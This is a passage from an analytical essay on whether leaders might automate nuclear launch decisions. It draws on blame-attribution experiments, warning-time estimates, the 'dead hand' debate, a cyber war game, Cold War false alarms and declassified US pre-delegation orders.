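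Abdication would probably matter more for a president than for a judge. Judges use many kinds of expert advice, and the public may not know or care how they weigh it. But most people would expect a president to decide personally whether to use nuclear weapons.

Officials may expect more protection from blame than the public gives them. Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's study of bail hearings in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expect part of the blame for a mistake to fall on the recommendation. Managers seem to expect less protection from algorithms. Leib and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred human advisers. A leader who wrongly believed that the blame would fall on a machine would still have a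 reason to install one.

Governments as a whole may find it hard to escape blame too. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands for *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*. Respondents held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff, and assigned them more responsibility when they had developed the algorithm themselves than when an outside company had. A leader might therefore attract slightly less blame by buying a launch system from a contractor than by having the armed forces build it. That advantage could easily disappear if an inquiry found that the contractor had built exactly what the government ordered.

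### Blame for mistakes in war

The experiments closest to the subject concern drones. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans. They varied how much control a person or a machine had over the weapon, and asked how much people blamed the drone operator when a mistake killed civilians. People blamed the operator less as the machine's autonomy rose. Their trust in the weapon's reliability hardly changed, so they were not simply excusing operators for relying on a better machine.

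The operators in Zwald and colleagues' scenarios mostly did not absorb the blame. This goes against a common worry, which the researcher Madeleine Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", that the nearest human operator will take the blame when an automated system fails, even if they had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

Some of the operator's blame may have moved to the machine, but this is less clear. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, gave 628 people stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a person and a machine each acted independently. People blamed whichever had broken a norm, and blamed machines as much as humans for doing so. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

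A person who gives instructions may also be blamed less than whoever carries them out. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a person and an AI system swapped roles, with one giving instructions and the other hacking bank accounts. When the two had a medium level of agency, participants put more blame on whichever one did the hacking. A leader who switched on a fully automated system would resemble the instructor, and the machine would carry out the launch. If officers had to send the final order, they might take much of the blame instead.

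These findings do not establish that machines generally take the blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites two experiments on automated driving with opposite results. In one, people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both had made an error. In the other, people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested.

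### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes them hard to compare.

| Experiment | What the person handed over | Harm | Effect on that person's blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bartling and Fischbacher, human delegate | The whole choice | A few francs | 69% less punishment |
| Bartling and Fischbacher, die | The whole choice | A few francs | 36% less punishment |
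| Feier and colleagues, algorithm | The whole task | Lost earnings | Somewhat larger reward after failure |
| Leib and colleagues, AI advice | Nothing | Lost donation | 20% less punishment |
| Ozer and colleagues, AI advice | Nothing | One death | No reduction |
| Zwald and colleagues, drone | Varying control of the weapon | Civilian deaths | Less blame as autonomy rises |

Unlike someone who follows advice, someone who fully delegates a choice can say that they did not make it. This difference matters in the previous section's illustration, where a leader who decided personally could expect 100 units of blame and valued control at 30. If delegating to a machine worked like delegating to the Zurich die, it would reduce blame by 36 units, to 64. (The 64 already includes any blame for abdication, since the students punished the chooser for everything at once.) After subtracting 30 for lost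 control, the leader would gain 6. If a decision aid worked like the advice in Leib and colleagues' experiment, it would reduce blame by 20 with no loss of control, so the leader would prefer it. But if the public treated the leader like Ozer and colleagues' judge, the aid would not reduce blame at all, and the leader would slightly prefer full automation.

Receiving advice at all reduced blame in two of the studies but not in the third. This may be because those two involved selfishness and racial bias, which are faults of motive, and bad advice offers a kinder explanation of why someone acted as they did. The judge in the third study had simply made a mistake, so there was no bad motive to explain away. A leader who launched on a false alarm would also have made a mistake, so the results for the judge are probably the better guide.

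The drone results don't transfer easily to a leader either, because an operator uses whatever weapon the armed forces supply, but a leader would have decided to automate. The Zurich students made a similar distinction. When a delegate was unfair, they punished the chooser, who could have prevented the unfair split, by 1.31 points. When the chooser was unfair, they punished the second student, who could not have prevented it, by only 0.75. If people think that somebody must answer for dead civilians, they could even shift blame from the operator to the leader, and an experiment that asks only about the operator would miss this.

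The size of the harm is the hardest difference to judge. In Zurich, the unfair split cost each loser four points, or 12 francs. People might forgive a chooser who used a die to take 12 francs but never forgive a leader who used a machine to kill a million people. Ozer and colleagues and Zwald and colleagues both asked about deaths but got different results, so the presence of deaths doesn't by itself determine whether delegating reduces blame. A catastrophe would also bring far more scrutiny. Participants usually learn who made a decision from a sentence or two, while a public inquiry would spend months investigating who approved the launch system, who warned against it and what the leader had known.

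### An experiment about a nuclear launch

No published experiment appears to have measured how much people would blame a head of government for an automated nuclear launch. Surveys about autonomous weapons more often ask whether people support using them. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, asked this in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. A conference paper, *Is Morality a Convenience?*, does examine whether Americans judge moral responsibility for civilian casualties in AI-enabled warfare differently when they feel more threatened.

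A suitable experiment would be fairly easy to run. Respondents would read that sensors had reported a missile attack, and then one of five accounts of how the country responded:

- The leader decided alone.
- The leader followed a computer's recommendation.
- The leader rejected the computer's recommendation.
- An officer decided, using authority the leader had given in advance.
- A system the leader had switched on decided, with no further human choice.

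The account with the officer is needed to separate the effect of using a machine from the effect of delegating at all. In each account the decision would turn out to be a mistake, either launching on a false alarm or holding fire during a real attack. The number of deaths would also vary, perhaps two thousand or two million, to test whether blame shifts less easily as the harm grows. This makes 20 versions. With 200 people reading each, the experiment would need 4,000 respondents, and 800 would read about each arrangement. That is enough to detect a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations between two arrangements, which is smaller than the effects of 0.16 to 0.28 in Ozer and colleagues' first two samples.

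Respondents would rate the blame of the leader, the officers, the builders and the machine on separate scales. Leib and colleagues asked participants to divide responsibility between two parties, and suspect that this made participants think of responsibility as a fixed amount. Respondents give up nothing by rating blame, so the experiment should also ask whether they would vote for the leader again or want the leader prosecuted, and let them donate part of their payment to a campaign for prosecution.

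Another 800 people would read a scenario with no alarm. Half would learn only that the leader had secretly automated the launch decision, and half that the leader had kept control of it. The difference in blame between the two groups would estimate A, the blame for abdication. Subtracting A from the leader's blame after a mistaken automated launch would leave sM, the leader's part of the blame for the mistake itself. The estimate would be rough, because people may resent abdication much more once it has led to a disaster.

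The choice of respondents also matters. *Motivated causal judgments and responsibility for civilian casualties in military conflicts* (2026) proposes that people favour their own side when they judge who caused civilian deaths. Citizens of the country that launched might accept that a machine had failed, while citizens of the country it hit might put all the blame on the leader. The experiment should therefore run in at least two nuclear-armed states, with respondents in each judging both a launch by their own country and a launch against it.

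Finally, former ministers, legislators and senior officers should predict the public's answers. A leader would rely on such predictions when deciding whether to automate, and the Kentucky judges and the German students suggest that these predictions can be wrong in either direction.

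## Short warning times and the fear of losing the ability to retaliate

Even a leader who cared nothing about blame might want a machine to decide, because a missile attack leaves so little time. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) estimates that a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russia, that one fired from a submarine takes about 15, and that a president might have "at most, six minutes" to decide. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) instead gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack, and only minutes for missiles fired from submarines or from nearby.

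### The minutes of a missile attack

The exact timing of the American procedure is secret, so the table uses round numbers, chosen only for illustration, to fit the procedure's steps into Lowther and McGiffin's two flight times.

| Step | Land-based missile (minutes after launch) | Submarine missile (minutes after launch) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellites detect the heat of the engines | 0–1 | 0–1 |
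| Officers judge whether the attack is real | 1–4 | 1–3 |
| Advisers join the conference and somebody reaches the president | 4–8 | 3–5 |
| An officer briefs the president on the options | 8–10 | 5–6 |
| The president decides | 10–20 | 6–9 |
| The president reads out the code and the command center sends the order | 20–23 | 9–11 |
| Crews check the order and launch | 23–28 | 11–14 |
| Warheads land | 30 | 15 |

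On these numbers, the president has ten minutes to think about an attack by land-based missiles and three to think about one from submarines. Some of the evidence would arrive during that time. Ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, perhaps ten minutes after a launch from Russia, and software cannot shorten that delay.

Software could shorten other steps by comparing readings from different sensors, preparing the briefing and formatting the order. If it saved one minute in assessing the submarine attack and another in sending the order, the president would have five minutes instead of three. Hays thinks AI could also make the warning data clearer, which would leave time for longer conferences with more people. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that earlier detection could give leaders time to think carefully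 instead of making a snap judgment under pressure.

Once decision aids have saved this time, full automation can save only the minutes spent reaching the leader, briefing them and waiting for their answer. In most attacks, saving those minutes would bring no benefit. If missiles have to leave their silos by the fourteenth minute, launching them in the fourth has no advantage, and it removes ten minutes in which somebody might discover a mistake.

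Saving the time a leader takes to decide matters only if the missile's flight is too short for a person to respond. In the submarine example, with software helping, everything except the president's decision takes ten minutes, including a spare minute at the end. A president who decided in one minute could therefore respond to any missile that flew for 11 minutes or more. A fully automated system with no crews might need only four minutes, so it would make a difference for flights of roughly four to 11 minutes.

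Some weapons may fall in that range. Lowther and McGiffin quote an engineer at RAND, an American research organisation, who said that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Such a missile flies under power at five times the speed of sound or more. At that minimum speed, it would cover about 550 kilometres in six minutes. A missile launched from the sea could therefore reach Washington but not the American missile silos in Montana, Wyoming and North Dakota, so the quickest attacks threaten the leader more than the weapons.

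Lowther and McGiffin also worry about cruise missiles that fly low and are hard to detect. These missiles are dangerous because they could arrive without any warning, even though most fly slower than sound. A faster decision would not help if no sensor had detected the attack.

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

Lowther and McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, concluded that the United States might need an automated system based on AI. The president would choose a response to each kind of attack in advance. The system would then detect an attack, pick one of the approved responses and order it. They thought it would do far more than the Soviet Perimeter system because it would assess the incoming missiles itself. Field (2019) pointed out in *Strangelove redux* that it would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion before launching.

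Lowther and McGiffin saw drawbacks in three alternatives. The United States could put its land-based missiles on trucks and trains so that more would survive a first strike, but many Americans, possibly including the country's leaders, would die before it responded. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike, which Lowther and McGiffin called antithetical to American values. Or it could place missiles close to its enemies' borders, so that enemy leaders had equally little time and might prefer to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin thought this approach had led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but it would lead to a race if one nuclear power refused to take part.

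They were more hesitant than their title suggests. They wrote that their main concern was the shrinking time, whichever remedy the country chose. They called AI's failures "numerous" and thought it was perhaps best suited to helping people detect an attack and choose a planned response. But they expected this help to ease the time pressure only a little. Their case for going beyond a decision aid therefore depends on the president's six-minute window and on the assumption that the president must respond within it.

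Horowitz challenged that assumption at the time, telling Field that a country with a secure second strike "can probably absorb some of these variations in speed" because it can retaliate later. American submarines at sea would survive the attack, so the president could let the six minutes pass. O'Brien (2019) argued in *Whither Skynet?* that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue", while accepting that Russia was fielding new and threatening weapons.

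Lowther and McGiffin answer that a second strike comes only after a country has suffered a first one. That is true, but launching on warning does not stop the incoming warheads either. An automated launch would save American lives only if the prospect of it deterred the attack, or if it destroyed weapons the enemy had not yet fired.

A country could also launch after the first nuclear explosions, which Hays describes as an option between launching on warning and riding out the whole attack. The United States deliberately does not say which of the three it would choose. If it waited for an explosion, it could lose some of its missiles, but it would have almost no doubt that the attack was real. American satellites, mostly GPS satellites, already carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions.

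The case for waiting depends on submarines staying hidden. In Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider predicts that submarines will become easier to find and warns that relying on them alone could make a nuclear force less resilient. Horowitz is more skeptical that they can be found, because underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly, and tracking submarines would take a huge number of sensors.

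Since even hidden submarines need an order, a leader with plenty of weapons that would survive may still fear losing the ability to retaliate.

### A war game about threatened command links

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a war game to study how people respond to that fear. The 580 players, in 115 teams, took part at American universities and military colleges, in Norway, Argentina and Thailand, and online. About 71% were American, 56% had at least 15 years of professional experience, and 16% described themselves as nuclear experts.

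Each team acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, a neighbour with equal forces had taken control of a disputed region after stirring up an uprising there. Most teams also played a second, more dangerous scenario, in which the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario they played.

The researchers randomly varied what the teams knew about cyberattacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Some teams learned that the neighbour could probably cut off their ability to launch nuclear weapons, and that it was unclear how to fix the weakness. Others learned that they could cut off the neighbour's ability to launch. A third group learned both, and a control group learned neither.

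Fear for their own command links did not push players into striking first. In the second scenario, 21% of the teams that had only the cyberweapon used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of those that had both the cyberweapon and the weakness. None of the other teams did. Among players who had only the weakness, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons.

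But many teams with the weakness tried to ensure they could retaliate without the threatened links, by delegating the launch decision in advance or even automating it. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another wanted to bring its NC3 "to an autonomous level". A team with both the weakness and the weapon authorised lower commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could have started a nuclear war.

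Schneider and colleagues write that "many teams" chose pre-delegation or automation, but do not say how many teams that was or how many chose each. The game therefore shows that fear of losing command links can lead people to consider automation, but not how common that reaction is.

Several features of the game probably made automation more attractive than it would be in reality. The researchers deliberately described a worst case, and note that such a powerful cyberattack is unlikely unless a state has built a very centralised NC3 with few backups. No opponent responded to the players' plans, and no automated system could malfunction. The players also had about three hours for both scenarios, whereas a real state would need years to build and test such a system, so a leader could not turn to one in a crisis unless it already existed.

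Leaders can respond to the same fear in other ways. One player wrote that the weakness had encouraged both "devolution and autonomy of nuclear command" and a return to analogue equipment. Schneider and colleagues recommend spreading command over more sites and adding more links between them. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) adds that an enemy has more reason to attack a few central sites if it sees that they control everything. In the *Texas National Security Review* interview, she concedes that resilient networks cost more and can loosen control. A leader who fears losing control might therefore resist these changes, even though they would make automation less necessary.

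### Which states would be most tempted

Horowitz predicts that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. Automation offers speed but may make mistakes more likely. A state that can retaliate even after being attacked gains little from the speed, so it has less reason to accept the added risk of mistakes.

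The United States fits this prediction. Its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack is secure, and Horowitz thinks this may be why senior officials have sounded unenthusiastic about putting AI into the core of the nuclear system.

Russia fits the prediction less well, because its missiles on submarines and trucks leave little doubt that it can retaliate. Horowitz suggests that Russia may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war because it believes its conventional forces are weaker than America's, and he points to Russian interest in uncrewed bombers and in Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. But a drone that sets off on a leader's order leaves the launch decision with the leader. The Soviet Union built Perimeter mainly because it feared decapitation, so the prediction works better if confidence in a second strike includes confidence that somebody will be able to order it.

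North Korea is a stronger case. It has a small nuclear arsenal, and its enemies have far better conventional forces, some only minutes away by missile. Schneider thinks something as minor as new doubts about its command links could lead it to use nuclear weapons first. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law allows the country to strike pre-emptively if it judges that a fatal attack on important targets is coming. The law also provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the nuclear command system. "Automatically" could just mean that officers would carry out a plan made in advance, and there is no public evidence that a computer would launch the missiles.

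The war game only partly supports Schneider's view of North Korea. Players who feared for their command links became more cautious about using nuclear weapons, though some also wanted to automate them. But the game's two states were equally strong, and a much weaker state might behave differently.

Horowitz also names Pakistan as a state that might be tempted to automate, but gives no evidence that it has been. China's history suggests that the prediction may not hold for every state. For decades China had a small and fairly vulnerable nuclear force, yet by most accounts it stored the warheads apart from the missiles. It seems to have accepted slower retaliation in return for tighter control. The prediction implies that China should be less tempted to automate now that it has more missiles and better submarines.

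The type of government may also matter. Horowitz argues that autocrats often distrust their own soldiers and might welcome a system that put fewer people between them and a launch. Russia and North Korea are both autocracies, so if either automated its launch decisions, it would be hard to tell whether its leaders did so because they feared a foreign attack or because they feared their own officers.

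Horowitz doubts that even states that fear decapitation would automate fully, since armed forces want weapons that work and that they control. He expects the danger to be greatest when people trust a new technology more than it deserves, and to fall as they learn its limits. His prediction rests on reasoning about incentives, because there is still very little evidence about how states are putting AI into their nuclear forces.

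### Four false alarms

A leader who automates launch decisions to respond faster also removes a human check on whether the warning is real. Four Cold War false alarms show how such checks worked.

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive missile attack. It was picking up echoes from the Moon, which was rising over Norway. Officers at NORAD doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. An automated launch rule would have taken his location into account only if its designers had included it.

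On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a large Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, and officers held a threat assessment conference, the early stage when they judge whether a warning is real. They contacted the sensor sites, which had detected nothing. As Hays notes, the alarm never reached the next stage, a missile attack conference.

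A faulty computer chip caused another alarm in June 1980. Displays showed a changing number of incoming missiles, and the totals differed between command centers. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had detected no attack.

The best-known case occurred in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the centre that received data from the country's new warning satellites. The system signalled the launch of one American missile and then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a malfunction. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably caused the false alarm.

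Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. A computer would probably not have launched in 1983 either, if it had been programmed to require agreement between satellites and radars. In 1979 and 1980, a computer connected directly to the sensors would have detected no attack, but one that relied on the data shown on the screens might have launched.

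Automation bias could weaken the human checks. Field describes an experiment in which pilots said they would not believe an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. But they did believe one in a simulator, and afterwards they remembered supporting evidence that had never existed. Horowitz told Field that a future Petrov might not use his own judgment, or that there might be no person in that role.

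Schneider's experience suggests that more sensors can make this kind of judgment harder. As a young Air Force officer in South Korea in the early 2000s, she had to watch a screen and call the general if North Korea seemed to be attacking. Once, when she saw something moving south, a more experienced colleague explained that certain sensors tended to malfunction at that time of day. She could ignore the data from those sensors and trust the rest. With today's many sensors, she thinks she would have to trust all of the data or none of it.

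### How likely it is that an alarm is real

Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years on average, that the system detects 99% of real attacks, and that it gives one false alarm every ten years. Over 1,000 years, it would give 0.99 true alarms on average and 100 false ones. The chance that any one alarm is real would be

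0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%

The table shows how this chance changes if false alarms become rarer and everything else stays the same.

| One false alarm every | Chance that an alarm is real |
| --- | --- |
| 10 years | 1% |
| 100 years | 9% |
| 1,000 years | 50% |
| 10,000 years | 91% |
| 100,000 years | 99% |

The three American alarms between 1960 and 1980 average about one every seven years, so one every ten years is a reasonable figure for alarms serious enough to worry people. For an automated system, the relevant rate is how often a false alarm would meet all its conditions for launching. That rate could be much lower, but nobody could test a system long enough to confirm a rate of one in 100,000 years.

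A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. If satellites gave a false alarm every ten years and radar wrongly confirmed one in 100 of those, both together would give a false alarm once in 1,000 years, and an alarm from both would be real about half the time. A machine that launched before the radar could detect anything would lose this improvement. The improvement also disappears if one fault affects both sensors' data, as happened in 1979, when training data appeared on NORAD's screens.

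The chance of a real attack also depends on events. If a crisis raised it to one in ten per year, about half the alarms would be real even with a system that gave a false alarm every ten years. A leader who switched on an automated system only in a crisis would therefore see a larger share of real alarms. However, crises may also cause more false alarms, because forces move about and enemies may interfere with each other's sensors.

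How sure a leader needs to be depends on what waiting would cost. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, W the harm of launching on a false alarm, and L the harm of waiting during a real attack. Launching does less expected harm than waiting only if

p > W / (W + L)

A state with secure submarines loses little by waiting, so L is small. If W is 99 times as large as L, the leader should launch only when at least 99% sure that an attack is real, which in the example requires a system with no more than one false alarm in 100,000 years. A leader who expected to lose every nuclear weapon might think L was as large as W, and would then need to be only 50% sure. That leader could accept a system with one false alarm in 1,000 years, even though about half of the launches it led to would be mistakes.

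## Launch authority given in advance to officers in the United States and Britain

The United States and Britain have both handed part of the launch decision to officers, for fear that nobody would survive to give the order. In late 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions that allowed a few senior American commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him first. Historians had known the outline for some years, but almost none of the paperwork was public until 1998. That year the National Security Archive, a private research institute that presses the government to release secret papers, published *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority*.

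### Eisenhower's instructions

Eisenhower first gave advance authority for air defence, allowing American forces in late 1956 to fire nuclear weapons at bombers attacking US territory. He approved wider guidelines in May 1957, and the State and Defense departments spent more than two years turning them into instructions for individual commanders. These commanders included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic.

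In *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, published in part by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the Joint Chiefs of Staff described the authority to Strategic Air Command as an emergency measure, needed because an attack might cut commanders off from the president. It applied only when there was clearly no time for the president or a successor to decide, and it lapsed as soon as a commander could reach one of them.

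American planners had good reason to take decapitation seriously, because they planned to attack Soviet leadership in the same way. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) describes a war plan from about 1960 that gave first priority to "immediate, automatic" attacks on 11 political and military headquarters, seven in the Soviet Union and four in East Germany.

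In March 1964, Lyndon Johnson approved an updated version of Eisenhower's advance authorization, on the understanding that it was "basically the same". *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* gives the clearest summary of the conditions. In it, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, explained them to Johnson that September, listing four emergencies.

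| Emergency | Duty to contact the president | Permitted targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear attack on the United States from air or space | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air |
| Imminent missile attack from the sea | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States (retaliation) | Every effort | The Soviet Union |
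| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Every effort that would not endanger the command | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

The main reason for the first two rules was therefore speed, and for the third it was the risk of losing the president. The fourth addressed both concerns. It also allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack, so a general in Germany whose troops were being overrun could have used nuclear weapons first.

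Eisenhower worried about how officers would apply such rules. At a meeting in December 1958, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, he asked whether, if a submarine fired two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, the commander would decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force. Eisenhower cited the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the kind of incident he did not want turned into a major war. He pointed out that the possible conditions were infinitely varied. Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, replied that the paper set out only principles and that detailed instructions would follow.

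Anyone writing a launch rule for a computer would have the same difficulty. The drafters dealt with it partly by referring to a "major assault" on a "major U.S. force" and leaving commanders to judge what counted as major. Eisenhower then sent Thomas Gates, Quarles's successor, to make sure that the commanders were of "one mind" about the "letter and spirit" of the text, according to Burr (2001). A programmer would have had to replace "major" with a number, and could not have relied on a computer to follow the spirit of the text.

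The political scientist Peter Roman, who called the arrangement "Ike's Hair Trigger", asked why civilian leaders would willingly reduce their control over something so critical and accept the added danger. Burr answers that Eisenhower did not expect Soviet leaders to choose their own destruction, and trusted his commanders not to exceed their instructions. Nothing in the released papers suggests that Eisenhower wanted somebody else to take the blame. He left a long record of his own part in the decision and kept asking for tighter wording, whereas in the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated most when they could give the vaguest instructions.

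Deterrence is a less likely motive for these particular instructions, because Eisenhower kept them secret. Only six or seven commanders were to read them, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Soviet planners may still have guessed that something of the kind existed. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for the RAND Corporation and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, argues that without authority outside Washington "there would be no real basis for nuclear deterrence" (quoted in Norris 2018). That explains why a government would want to delegate, but one that did so to deter an enemy would presumably have let the enemy know.

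### How far down the authority went

Ellsberg also found that more people than Eisenhower's six or seven thought they could start a nuclear war. Radio links between Washington and the Pacific failed for part of almost every day in the late 1950s. In the passage reproduced in GPAX's *The Doomsday Machine Summary*, he writes that commanders there had, with Eisenhower's permission, delegated their authority to subordinates for use when communications failed.

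Ellsberg's best-known example is a major at Kunsan in South Korea, who in 1960 had 12 aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb. Ellsberg told reporters in the late 1970s that the major "felt he could order these planes into action" (Papers Past, *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*).

This is hard to reconcile with the minutes of December 1958. As the National Security Archive reads them, Eisenhower did not want the authority passed down without his specific approval, even to the general commanding the Seventh Army in Europe. Ellsberg may have seen an exception that Eisenhower had approved, the officers in the Pacific may have stretched their instructions, or the major may have confused what he was able to do with what he was allowed to do. The papers released so far don't show which of these happened. By 1968, at least, the instructions for the most important commands did set out how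 a commander's "personal authority" would pass to somebody else if he was unavailable.

### Kennedy, Johnson and the risk of being found out

In January 1961 Bundy warned John F. Kennedy that a subordinate commander could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative if he could not reach you". Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises. No released paper gives his reason. Ellsberg, who had raised the matter with Kennedy's staff, suggests that Kennedy did not want to reverse a decision by the "great commander" who had preceded him. If so, fear of blame played a part, since Kennedy would have been open to criticism for cancelling the arrangement, whereas Eisenhower would have shared any criticism for keeping it. This is Ellsberg's interpretation, though, and he had strong views on the subject.

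Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, changed his position on pre-delegation without public explanation. In January 1963 he told colleagues that it was "not in the US interest", because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He thought only the president should decide how to respond. Fourteen months later he recommended that Johnson approve the updated instructions. Censors removed the one observation of his own that he included in his memorandum.

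The best evidence of a president worrying about responsibility comes from the 1964 election campaign, when Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, was talking about commanders' authority to use nuclear weapons. By 12 August, Bundy was reading Johnson a draft reply, according to the catalogue entry for Discover LBJ's *Telephone conversation # 4900* (1964). On 16 September, in Seattle, Johnson told the public that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons.

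Six days later Bundy advised Johnson that the Seattle statement was inaccurate and left him open "to the charge of deception". Bundy preferred a statement admitting that instructions existed for "very specialized contingencies". The next day he wrote the summary of the four emergencies and suggested distinguishing weapons used high in the air or at sea from weapons that would destroy cities. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs went to see Eisenhower, who could have contradicted Johnson. Johnson never corrected the statement. Discover LBJ's entry for *Telephone conversation # 5692* (1964) records that on 26 September he and Bundy discussed repeating it.

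No commander had used a weapon, so the danger to Johnson came from having delegated the decision and denied it. The blame for abdication is A in the earlier condition for delegating, and secrecy kept it close to zero.

Secrecy would also have made it easier to shift blame after a mistaken launch. The public believed that only the president could give the order, so a surviving president could have called the launch unauthorised and blamed the general. The general's written instructions would have supported his defence, but they were top secret. This is an inference, and no released document shows anyone planning to use the secrecy this way. The documents record a more ordinary reason for it. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, feared that allies would hear of the arrangement and restrict American weapons on their territory, or even expel American forces.

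### The Furtherance instructions

By March 1964 the instructions were code-named "Furtherance". Their contents became much clearer when the government released the minutes of a 14 October 1968 meeting, the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968). Clark Clifford, who had succeeded McNamara, told Johnson that the orders covered cases in which the president "has been killed or cannot be found". If the United States was attacked in those circumstances, commanders were to make "a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China".

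The orders fixed the size of the response and the countries it would hit in advance, regardless of who had attacked or how badly. Officers had to establish that an attack had happened and that the president was dead or missing. American planners had estimated that their 1962 war plan would kill 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China. The plan had changed by 1968, so those figures give only an idea of the scale.

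Clifford proposed three changes:

- The response could go to either country instead of both, and could be limited.
- Commanders would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.
- Commanders would receive two documents instead of one. The second was a summary of nuclear agreements with other countries.

He objected to the old rule because an attack might be small or accidental. Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, called the change essential and told Johnson, "This was dangerous." Every member of the Joint Chiefs agreed to the revision, and Johnson approved it the next day.

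The old orders may not always have worked as Clifford described. The 1959 instructions authorised retaliation against "the enemy identified as responsible for the attack", and Bundy's 1964 summary mentioned a strategic attack only on the Soviet Union. President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (1957), an early draft, limited commanders to the size and number of weapons necessary. The limits on size and on the choice of enemy seem to have disappeared sometime between that draft and 1968.

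The war plan is a plausible explanation. The first Single Integrated Operational Plan, drawn up in 1960, called for a massive attack on the whole Soviet bloc, including China. David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, objected that this was "unfair" to a country that might have done nothing. A revised plan soon let the president exempt individual countries. But Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, infers that the Furtherance instructions of 1964 contained no explicit exemption for China. If that is right, China would have been spared only if the president was alive and remembered to exempt it.

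Burr also concludes that the old orders required a full nuclear attack even in response to a conventional one, but the minutes support only part of this. Clifford said that the planned response to a conventional attack was nuclear, without saying that it was full-scale, and Bundy's summary had limited that response to the attacking forces. The narrower reading seems safer to me until the government releases the rest of the 1964 text.

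Regardless of that detail, Furtherance shows that a fixed rule can still contain a serious fault after repeated review. Senior officials had reviewed these instructions under three presidents, including a defence secretary who worried about accidental explosions, yet the orders made no allowance for one. No event had exposed the fault, because nobody had ever needed to carry out the orders. In 1967, an officer who knew that a single stray missile had landed and that China had not fired it could have spared China only by disobeying his orders, while a computer following the same rule would have attacked both the Soviet Union and China.

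Clifford gave only one motive, "to prevent a breakdown in the chain of command". Blame would have mattered little to Johnson, since the orders applied when he was dead or missing. It is not known why the revision came so late. Officials exchanged papers on Furtherance from 1965 to 1967, but most of that file is still secret.

Bruce Blair, a Brookings analyst and former missile launch officer, found that pre-delegation continued after Johnson's presidency until at least the late 1980s. In 1998 the White House refused to comment, but other sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*). It is not publicly known whether any remain today.

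### Locks on the weapons

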